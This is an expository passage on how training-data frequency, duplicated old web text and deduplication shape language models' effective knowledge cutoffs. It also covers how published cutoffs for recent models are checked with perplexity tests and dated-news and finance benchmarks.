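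Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. They also tested the effect of document count directly by training a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, and training the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions with few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall, but that alone is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell so much more on questions with many documents.

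When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents in these counts, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained related information, so ten "relevant" documents include about three that state the fact. The number of documents that mention the subject is a worse guide, and it did not correlate with accuracy among questions where subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The invented board game has 786 mentions in the Pile, but if only one page in 20 names the designer, about 39 pages connect the two, and a model may well get the designer wrong.

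For older facts, the choice of corpus makes little difference. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each corpus, and the rankings for C4 and the Pile had a correlation of 0.95.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did find numbers that look like thresholds, though for something narrower than knowing a fact. Inside a model, a list of numbers represents each word. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, one fixed linear formula turns the numbers for nearly any subject into the numbers for its answer. Merullo and colleagues tested whether such a formula existed for 25 kinds of fact. It worked reliably once subject and answer had appeared together often enough, on average across the relation:

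| Model | Training corpus | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | The Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | Dolma | about 4,000 |

How early in training the OLMo models reached the threshold made no difference. But a model can answer correctly without such a formula. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples. The 2,000 figure for GPT-J therefore shouldn't be used to test whether the model knows an entity.

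Gottesman and colleagues found further exceptions in a model with one billion weights trained on Wikipedia alone. During training, it learned 8% of the facts it had seen one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those it had seen more than a thousand times. The common facts it answered correctly had appeared with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or a description, more often than those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model may learn less from a page that names an entity once and then uses "it" than a raw count of mentions implies.

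Most entities appear rarely in a training corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus behind the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights. A few, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than the great majority. A new product or a local festival will usually rank well below any country. Frequency can also make a model look better informed than it is. Larger countries tend to get more mentions, so a model can often pick the larger of two just by choosing the one mentioned more often.

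If an entity appears rarely in text from before the cutoff, it may also be harder to teach the model about it later. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained three existing models further on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. How often an entity had appeared in the original pretraining text was the best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts, and the models learned little or nothing about the rare entities. All the entities came from Wikipedia pages in an older corpus, so the experiment did not test completely new names.

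### Why the last months before a cutoff are thin

Entities that appear shortly before a collection ends get less coverage in the corpus for several reasons. People have had less time to write about them. New pages also have fewer links for crawlers to follow and fewer of the votes that sources such as OpenWebText2 require. Some of the most informative text, such as histories, court judgments and expanded encyclopedia articles, has not been written yet.

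A second illustrative calculation shows how the first two effects combine. Suppose people write 100 pages a month about an entity. The collection contains every page that is at least six months old, half of those that are three months old, and in general a share $s/6$ of the pages that are $s$ months old. For an entity that appeared $T$ months before the end, with $T$ no greater than six, the number of pages collected is

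$$M(T) = 100 \int_0^T \frac{s}{6}\, ds = \frac{100\,T^2}{12}$$

An entity that appeared one month before the end of collection gets about 8 pages, and one that appeared three months before gets 75. One that appeared twelve months before gets 900 (300 from the newest six months and 600 from the six before). It is 12 times as old as the one-month-old entity but has 108 times as many pages. A news event may depart from this pattern, since much of the writing about it appears in the first few days.

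Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether 36 current models recognise 4,685 people, products and other named things. An entity's NameRank score is the share of models that recognise it. Each model receives the name and a short description and must describe the entity without searching. Another model checks whether the answer contains a specific, true fact that the description did not reveal. Invented people and products score 0.02 or less, so a clearly higher score reflects real knowledge.

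Li and Shi also scored 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and recorded how many views each event's English Wikipedia article received in its first year. The least-viewed tenth of events, typically with about 2,400 views, averaged a score of 0.61, while the most-viewed tenth, typically with 3.3 million, averaged 0.95. Peak views mattered about three times as much as how long the attention lasted. They attribute this to writers producing most of the text about an event while interest is highest.

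Events from 2023 scored 0.132 lower than events from 2021 that received equal attention. Events from 2022 scored only 0.033 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Shi suggest that the 2023 events scored lower because people are still writing about them and because some of the models have cutoffs within that year. The cutoffs can't explain much of the gap, since only three of the 36 models have cutoffs in late 2023 and only 22 events began in the last three months of that year. Assuming a third of all the events date from 2023, the year's average would fall by about 0.02 if those three models recognised none of the 22. A shortage of text about recent events is a better explanation for the rest, although Li and Shi did not measure the amount of text directly.

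### Names that are present but not recognised

Li and Shi conclude that presence in a training corpus is "necessary but far from sufficient" for recognition. The first half is close to true by definition, and the near-zero scores of invented names support it. (Invented research papers score 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the contents.)

For the second half, Li and Shi use two groups of people. The first is everyone listed as an author on the December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. The second is the contributors listed in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. Li and Shi compared models whose cutoffs fall before each document with models whose cutoffs fall after it. Because newer models recognise more of almost everything, they also measured how much recognition rose for established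 researchers and well-known names across the same split.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Change | Change for established names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 authors | 0.01 | 0.12 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5 system card contributors | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | +0.16 |

Neither group gained more than the established names did. Two groups are too few to establish a general rule, and both are long lists of contributors, so a document may mention each person only once. The result is therefore weak evidence about a product or an event with hundreds of articles devoted to it. The comparison also disadvantages people who start near zero. The DeepSeek authors' score rose twelvefold, which counts as a shortfall only because Li and Shi expected the same absolute rise as for names that many models already partly recognized.

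The corpora behind most of the 36 models are also private, so a cutoff after December 2024 does not prove that a model's training text included the DeepSeek report. Some of the GPT-5 contributors must have had a public record before the document that listed them, since models with earlier cutoffs recognised them slightly more often than models with later ones.

Kandpal and colleagues provide better evidence for the same claim, because they located the documents in open corpora and the models still got most of the rare facts wrong. But a few documents are sometimes enough, since BLOOM answered a quarter of the questions that had only about ten.

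Other comparisons by Li and Shi show that an entity can matter to many people and still rarely be mentioned by name. Tianshou, an open-source programming library, scores 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scores 0.22. None of the models' answers about the library included Weng's name. A website that tracked American visa appointments had close to a million users at its peak but scores only 0.39. Li and Shi attribute this to people telling one another what the site did without writing down its name.

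## Why a model's knowledge can stop before its newest data

A developer who reports a cutoff usually gives the date of the newest text in the training data. Most of the text is older, and where old and new text conflict, a model may follow the old text. If a corpus contains one Wikipedia dump from March 2023 and several copies of the same articles from 2019, the model may predict the 2019 wording best.

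In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date when a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*, stops. One model can have several effective cutoffs, since its encyclopedia text and its news text may come from different years. To illustrate the risk, they describe a person who asks a chatbot for tax advice when the model's reported cutoff is 2023 but its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

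### Finding an effective cutoff from perplexity

The method needs text with a known date, and web pages rarely have one. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) found that only about 17% of the pages in a 2019 archive came with a last-modified time from the server. In a sample from a 2023 archive, 70% of these times were within three seconds of the crawler's visit, apparently because the server had generated the page on request. Wikipedia avoids this problem because it keeps every past version of an article with its date.

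Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per article. They then did the following for each model:

1. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the perplexities and average the rest. (An article that was briefly replaced by a redirect, for example, can have a very unusual perplexity.)
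3. Rescale the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1.
4. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

If $P_m$ is the trimmed average for month $m$, the rescaled value is

$$r_m = \frac{P_m - \min_k P_k}{\max_k P_k - \min_k P_k}$$

The method works because articles change gradually. If a model learned from the March 2020 version of the Liverpool article, it was trained to predict that exact wording. The 2016 version lacks some of those sentences and the 2023 version has new ones, so perplexity should fall towards March 2020 and rise afterwards.

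Rescaling allows the timing of the minimum to be compared across models with different vocabularies, but it hides how deep the minimum is. The rescaled curve runs from 0 to 1 whether a model's average perplexity varies between 8.0 and 8.1 over the seven years or between 8 and 12.

For the *New York Times*, the researchers collected 500 articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and scored the first 256 tokens of each. News articles have no series of versions, so the sign of a cutoff is a rise in perplexity after the last month that the model saw. However, each month contains different articles, and some may be harder to predict regardless of the cutoff. A test in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a Classical Chinese model with a deliberate cutoff, has the same weakness because its text switches from one historical work to another at the year 1644. Its main statistic therefore uses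 only the later work. This problem affects the Wikipedia test less because every month covers the same topics.

For models with public training data, Cheng and colleagues could also check which versions of each article the model had seen. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens and searched them with the first 512 words of each article, using BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then compared each of the top ten results with all 85 versions of the article. For each version, they calculated the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by the length of the result. If the smallest value was below 0.2, they counted the result as a copy and assigned it to the month of the closest version. For example, if a 10,000-character document is closest to the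 June 2019 version and 300 changes away from it, its distance is 0.03 and it counts towards June 2019.

### Results for models trained on the Pile, C4 and RefinedWeb

On the news articles, the perplexity of the models whose crawl data ends in 2020 rises early that year, when the Pile's Common Crawl text ends. The effective cutoff was therefore close to the reported one for news, a resource that only grows.

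The Wikipedia results differ much more. The table compares the lowest month with the newest text that each model could have learned from. (The date for OLMo is the one that van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, read from a chart in *Dated Data*.)

| Model | Wikipedia dump in its data | Newest Common Crawl text | Lowest perplexity |
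|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia | March 2020, three times | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | a few months before RedPajama |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | mid-2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | none | February 2023 | January 2020 |

Only the models trained on the Pile have a sharp minimum, and it falls in March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia dump. The search of the training data also found more copies matching that month than any other.

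RedPajama's minimum comes almost four years before its Wikipedia dump. More than 80% of the Wikipedia-like documents in its training data match versions from before 2023, and most of these documents come from Common Crawl. The search for them probably understates the share of old versions, because it used each article's March 2023 text as the query and kept only ten results. LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo all have C4 in their training data, and Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the models' lag to C4's April 2019 crawl.

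Falcon-RW was trained only on RefinedWeb, a web corpus that leaves out everything on wikipedia.org so that developers can add a separate dump. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text still has a minimum, at January 2020, because other websites republish the articles. The minimum is shallow, with perplexity staying low from late 2019 to early 2021. "Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" recommends reading an effective cutoff as a distribution over time.

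The minima depend little on model size. Within each family, five sizes of Pythia and three of LLaMA reached their minimum at the same date, though the smaller models' curves were noisier. For the three C4-based models, the result also held with far fewer articles and became unreliable only at 50. The articles themselves can't explain the dates, because models with different training data have different minima on the same articles.

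### Old text in new crawls

A crawl collects whatever is online at the time, and much of that is old, as the age of C4's pages showed. Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia wording from as early as 2016 in crawls from 2023.

*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus built from repeated crawls of the German academic web, gives a more direct measurement. The corpus records every crawl in which each text appeared. In the February 2013 crawl, 92.4% of the tokens from web pages belonged to documents that no earlier crawl had captured. In the June 2025 crawl, the share was 40.5% for web pages and 8.3% for PDF files. Part of the decline is automatic, because later crawls are compared with more earlier ones. However, the comparison counts a page with a single changed word as new, so the share of old wording is probably higher than these figures imply.

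Common Crawl differs from this corpus because it samples a far larger web. Thompson reports that Common Crawl's 2019 and 2023 archives overlap by less than 0.4%, so most of the old text in a recent archive probably comes from old pages that the 2019 crawl missed and from copies of old articles at other addresses.

Repeat captures accumulate over many crawls, however. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles taken from FineWeb, whose developers removed repeated text within each crawl but not between crawls. The collection contains 79 million English articles, but keeping only the latest capture of each address leaves 21 million, so each article appears almost four times on average.

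These repeats make old pages overrepresented. Suppose each crawl has a 10% chance of capturing any given page. A page that has been online for 50 crawls then has five copies on average, and one that has been online for five crawls has half a copy, a ratio of ten to one. If the developers keep only one copy of each page across all crawls, the corpus has a 99.5% chance of containing the older page and a 41% chance of containing the newer one, which reduces the ratio to about 2.4 to one.

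### Copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication should remove most old versions, but it usually looks for identical or nearly identical text, and small differences are enough to defeat it. Cheng and colleagues found these examples:

- RefinedWeb contains two versions of a passage from the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers, which are one higher in the second version because someone added a reference earlier in the article.
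- C4 contains two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in line breaks, although its filter for repeated passages should have caught them.
- The Common Crawl part of RedPajama contains the article on Adam Sandler ten times, word for word, although its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

A stricter filter would remove more of these copies, but it may also make the model perform worse. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, FineWeb's developers found that models performed worse when trained on text deduplicated across all crawls than on text deduplicated within each crawl.

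The effect of repeats is also hard to measure in a small experiment, because a test run can be almost free of repeats when the full training run is not. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) simulates an extreme case, in which a corpus consists of 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each. The team's usual test run used 28 billion tokens. A random sample of that size would contain an average of 0.14 copies of each document, and only about 7% of the documents in it would appear more than once. A sample of one trillion tokens would contain an average of five copies of each.

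The order of deduplication also affects how new a text appears to be. *RedPajama* (2024) describes deduplicating the dataset's second version from the newest crawl back to the oldest. If a page had the same text in 2017 and 2022, this process kept the 2022 copy, whose crawl date makes the text look five years newer than it is. An older version with different wording may survive as a separate document.

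### Pythia with and without repeated text

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on both the standard Pile and a deduplicated copy, so comparing them shows the effect of the repeated text. Cheng and colleagues found that the models trained on the standard Pile have the sharp minimum at March 2020. With the repeats removed, the sharp minimum disappears and the effective cutoff moves earlier, towards the date of the Wikipedia text in the Pile's web pages.

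For example, suppose the Pile contains three copies of an article from March 2020, and its web pages also include versions from 2016 and 2018 that differ too much for the filter to match them. The March 2020 copies outnumber the old versions in the standard Pile, but deduplication leaves only one March 2020 copy alongside the two old versions.

The comparison between the original and deduplicated Pile is the best evidence that repetition affects the effective cutoff, because the newest text and its date are the same in both versions. The comparison is imperfect, since deduplication also removed repeated text from sources other than Wikipedia. The result also suggests that repeating the newest snapshot on purpose could make the effective cutoff later. EleutherAI had repeated Wikipedia for its quality, and the late effective cutoff was a side effect.

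### Newer models and other ways of measuring

van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models whose training data runs to December 2023. They also proposed a different measure, based on verb tense. They gave each model the words "In 1960 there", or the same words with another year, and compared the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely than the others is the model's implied current year.

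| Model | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | May 2019 | 2022 |

The Wikipedia minima are three to five years before the end of the data, so the lag has not gone away in newer models. The test's articles end in April 2023, so it could not have found a later date, but all five minima are well before that. The exact months are less reliable, because the two Llama 3.2 models have the same data cutoff but minima 18 months apart.

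Across 13 models, including the older ones, the implied year was wrong by 10 months on average and the perplexity minimum by 2.71 years. The paper concludes that tense is the better guide to when a model's training data ends. That seems right, but the comparison is unfair to the perplexity method, which estimates the date of one resource. For the five models trained on the Pile, the paper counts March 2020 as a six-month error because the Pile as a whole ends in September, but March 2020 is the correct date for the Pile's Wikipedia dump. Three of those five are deduplicated Pythia models, but their dates come from a chart of the standard ones.

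The tense measure is also a weak indicator of what a model knows. The same researchers tested the two OLMo 2 models, before any fine-tuning, on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the current answer for 4% of the prompts and an outdated answer for 81%. Yet the verb tenses these models use imply that the current year is 2023 or 2024.

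Other researchers have addressed specific weaknesses of the perplexity test. A score over every token reflects wording and layout as well as facts, so the Wikipedia test in *TiC-LM* (2025) scores only proper nouns and separates changed facts from unchanged ones, using complete dumps from 2014 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 dated historical events and adds a control, a modern Llama model with no historical cutoff. The control's scores stay roughly flat across the centuries, which makes it less likely that later events are inherently harder to predict. The paper notes that the measure still can't rule out that some later text leaked into the training data.

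All of these tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to given words, so they work on any model with public weights, even if its training data is private. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, which also had much earlier effective cutoffs than expected, and Google's Gemma, whose Wikipedia text matched roughly 2021. Many commercial chatbots return only text, so researchers have to ask them about dated events instead, as in *LLMLagBench* (2025).

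### Newer facts that a model has learned but doesn't use

A model can give an outdated answer even when its weights contain the newer fact. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. They then fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. Its score against the 2022 answers on other questions rose by up to 62%. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model those answers and must have made it more likely to use newer facts it had already learned.

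*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such cases are by testing four open models on 8,746 changes of office, such as one chief executive replacing another. In more than half of the changes, each model gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one. In 4% to 10% of the changes for which a model showed some knowledge of the newer name, it could produce that name when the question mentioned a date but preferred the old name otherwise. In these cases, putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

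For Llama 3.1, the highest of the four, this is about 7% of all the changes, while the old name was more probable in more than 50%. Preference for old facts therefore explains only a minority of the outdated answers in this test. In most of the others, a date in the question did not clearly bring out the newer name.

A single well-documented event can produce a much stronger effect. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that know about the reform. Asked which province an old address is in, 14 of these gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date after the reform to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%. Decades of text use the old names and only recent text uses the new ones, so the findings on effective cutoffs would predict a preference for the old names,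 but the test can't confirm that this is the cause.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) comes closer to explaining this for medical knowledge, because its researchers could inspect OLMo's training data. The data included medical reviews, many of them a decade old, and the researchers suggest that frequent mentions of older findings may fix them more firmly in the weights. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the data.

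### Effective cutoffs and new entities

The evidence for early effective cutoffs comes almost entirely from things that existed throughout the period. Cheng and colleagues removed 100 topics from their list because the articles did not go back to 2016, so an article on COVID-19 could not have qualified, however often people edited it. Their Wikipedia test therefore measures which version of an older topic a model has learned, not whether it has learned about a new one.

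Old copies of a country's Wikipedia article teach a model the name of a previous prime minister, but articles written before a new entity such as COVID-19 existed don't contradict a correct account of it. RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is mid-2019, but its data includes a complete Wikipedia dump from March 2023, so a model trained on it has very likely learned a good deal about the disease. Treating mid-2019 as the limit of that model's knowledge would wrongly classify COVID-19 as an emerging entity. Only the collection date of the newest source can establish that a model has not seen a name.

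Old copies of a page still reduce what a model learns about a new entity, because they take up space that newer versions could have filled. Much of the text about an entity is on pages about something else. For example, a stadium that opened in Liverpool in 2021 would appear in later versions of the city's article, but not in a copy from 2019. If four fifths of a corpus's copies of that article predate the stadium, only the remaining fifth can help the model connect it with the city.

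## How the cutoffs of current models are stated and measured

The training text of today's commercial models is private, so outsiders can't search it as Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's. That leaves two sources for a model's cutoff: the date its developer publishes and estimates from the model's answers. For some models the two agree to the month, and for others they are more than two years apart.

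### The dates that developers publish

Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for its Claude models. The training-data cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable-knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, has a reliable-knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training-data cutoff of July 2025. A gap of a few months is unsurprising, because little has been written about the most recent months when collection ends.

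The labels can mislead because Anthropic uses "knowledge cutoff" for two different Haiku 4.5 dates. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its help page for ordinary users, uses the term for the July date, while its developer page uses it for the February date.

The gap between the training data cutoff and the reliable knowledge cutoff has closed for Anthropic's newest models. Both dates for Claude Fable 5.1 are June 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current models. Anthropic may have found more text about recent months, or it may now set the reliable date more generously. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic's definition of the reliable date includes no test or threshold.

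OpenAI and Google publish a single knowledge cutoff for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the model of that name. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinCutBench* that Google also warns of a January 2025 limit in some subject areas.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary includes the names of the web crawlers and the period of collection. The template also has a field for the latest date the developer acquired any data.

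| Model | Reported knowledge cutoff | Newest training data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | some from July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | some from as late as 6 August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | no date found |

The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the last column come from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, so even the crawled text goes past the reported cutoff.

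These late dates don't show that GPT-6 Astra learned July's news. Both companies also train on AI-generated text and some users' conversations. A July conversation about spreadsheet formulas would count towards the latest date without teaching the model anything about July. Anthropic also uses printed texts it has acquired, and a book acquired in July 2026 could be decades old.

Some of the training data from June or July could mention a product launched in June, so anyone who wants a product that GPT-6 Astra cannot have been trained on should choose one that became public after 6 August, not one from May.

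### Finding a drop in answers about the news

The most direct way to check a reported cutoff is to ask the model about dated events and see after what date its answers get worse. To build *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, including one on who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions that a model could answer without training on the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

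Each tested model receives the question with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 (no overlap), 1 (partial overlap) or 2 (full agreement). On a sample of 500 questions its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 with one and 0.83 with the other.)

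An algorithm called PELT then divides the scores, in order of date, into segments. It chooses the cuts that keep scores close to the average of their own segment, and it adds a penalty for every cut so that random variation doesn't produce dozens of them. In a common version, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{i \in S_j} (y_i - \bar{y}_j)^2 + \beta m$$

where $y_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average score in segment $S_j$, $m$ is the number of cuts and $\beta$ is the penalty. Take the eight scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. As one segment their average is 1 and the squared differences add up to 6. A cut in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the sum falls to 1.5. The cut saves 4.5, so PELT makes it if the penalty is smaller than that. The method can find several cuts, and the researchers don't have to decide in advance how many there should be.

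| Model | Drops | Average score in successive segments | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 before the first drop | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights (Google) | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | August 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | July 2024 |

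Grok-4's results are consistent with its reported cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's last drop in score is also within about a month of the cutoff Anthropic reports, but its score had already fallen by a quarter almost two years earlier. GPT-OSS-120B's score drops only once, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI reports.

### Explaining an early drop

An early drop may result from older base data. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Anthropic may have pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text. The developer may also have trained the model to decline questions about recent events, so that it withholds facts it could have produced, or the corpus may contain less text about later events.

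The refusal rates help to separate these. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions before February 2023 and 46.8% of those between its two drops. A refusal shares nothing with the reference answer and should score 0, so dividing the average score by the share of questions answered gives the score on those answers:

$$\frac{1.25}{1 - 0.287} = 1.75 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.93}{1 - 0.468} = 1.75$$

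When Claude Sonnet 4 answered, it was as accurate after the first drop as before it, so the drop comes entirely from the model declining to answer more often. This could be because Anthropic trained it to be cautious, or because it knows fewer of the later events and declines to answer only when it doesn't know.

Older base data seems a weak explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's drop in February 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, averaged 1.62 on the same test until September 2023, so for that explanation to hold, Anthropic would have had to pretrain the newer model on older text than it used for the earlier one. Kimi K2, two Mistral models and the larger Gemma 3 also have their first drop within a week of Claude Sonnet 4's, and it would be odd if four companies had all stopped collecting their main text in the same month.

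Harder questions from February 2023 onwards probably do not explain the shared drop, because Grok-3, Grok-4 and GPT-4o do not show it. The most likely explanation is a combination of sparser training text about 2023 and greater caution in some models. Li and Shi found that models recognise events from 2023 less often than equally prominent events from 2021, which suggests the sparser text. A model trained to answer only when it is fairly sure would decline more questions about 2023, while a less cautious model would guess and sometimes be right.

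In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's refusals rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, and its score on the questions it answered fell from 0.77 to 0.28, so caution can't account for the drop. Its base data may be older, or its training text may cover recent months thinly. A model that averages only 0.72 in its best period needs many mentions to learn a fact, so its score will drop first in thinly covered months. The Gemma 3 models give this second explanation some support. The version with 4 billion weights scores 0.36 in its best period and drops in January 2024, four months before the last drop of the larger one. If Google trained both on the same text, the difference comes from how much each retained.

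### Measuring month by month with forced answers

A test can prevent refusals by requiring the model to choose an answer. *FinCutBench*, by Li and colleagues, does this with 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The model must answer without searching, and a guess is right 25% of the time. The questions cover economic figures and policy, industries, market movements and the prices of particular shares. Li and colleagues assign each question to the month in which the answer became public, which can be later than the month the fact describes.

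They ask every question three times and average the results for each month. If a statistical test finds that accuracy declined, they fit a curve with a high level $H$, a straight decline and a low level $L$:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} H & t \le s \\[2pt] H - (H-L)\,\dfrac{t-s}{b-s} & s < t < b \\[4pt] L & t \ge b \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the last month at the high level and $b$, the "FinCut Boundary", is the first month at the low level. Li and colleagues repeat the fit with a stricter rule for the length of the low stretch and accept the dates only if neither moves by more than a month. They then draw 1,000 new samples of the questions and repeat the whole analysis on each to see how much the boundary depends on which questions they asked.

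| Model | Reported cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
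| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights | none | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | none | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | none | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | none | no decline found | |

The stated dates for Claude and Gemini match the measured ones to the month, and Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's dates as relatively conservative. Anthropic's date marks the end of the period in which a model's knowledge is most reliable, so it should match $s$, where accuracy starts to fall, but it matches $b$, where accuracy has finished falling. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline begins in October 2025, eight months before the date through which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable. This result is for finance, and the model may keep up better with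 other subjects.

The same distinction makes OpenAI's date for GPT-6 Astra look more accurate. A boundary in June means that the model still had some extra knowledge of May, when OpenAI's crawling ended. Its reported cutoff is therefore about one month early, although Li and colleagues count the difference as two months. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge because only a third of its resampled boundaries fall exactly in June.

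The method dates a boundary better when accuracy falls further. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower in the last four months of its test window than in the first four, while Gemini's was only 10 points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37% in January 2025 to 27% in February, but fewer than half of the resampled boundaries fall on the February date, so the exact match with Anthropic's date is partly luck. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy does not decline. The method can detect a cutoff only if the model retained enough facts from before it.

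To check that the questions hadn't become harder, Li and colleagues tested them on four Qwen2.5 models released before the test windows began. These models scored close to 25% throughout, and their accuracy fell by only three to five points between the first and last four months. The boundary also appeared in a separate task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol recalled the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies. It was correct 87% of the time for results published before its decline and 31% of the time for results published after its boundary.

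### Asking a model for its own cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff is quick but unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the cutoff that both xAI and *LLMLagBench* report. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured drop in performance.

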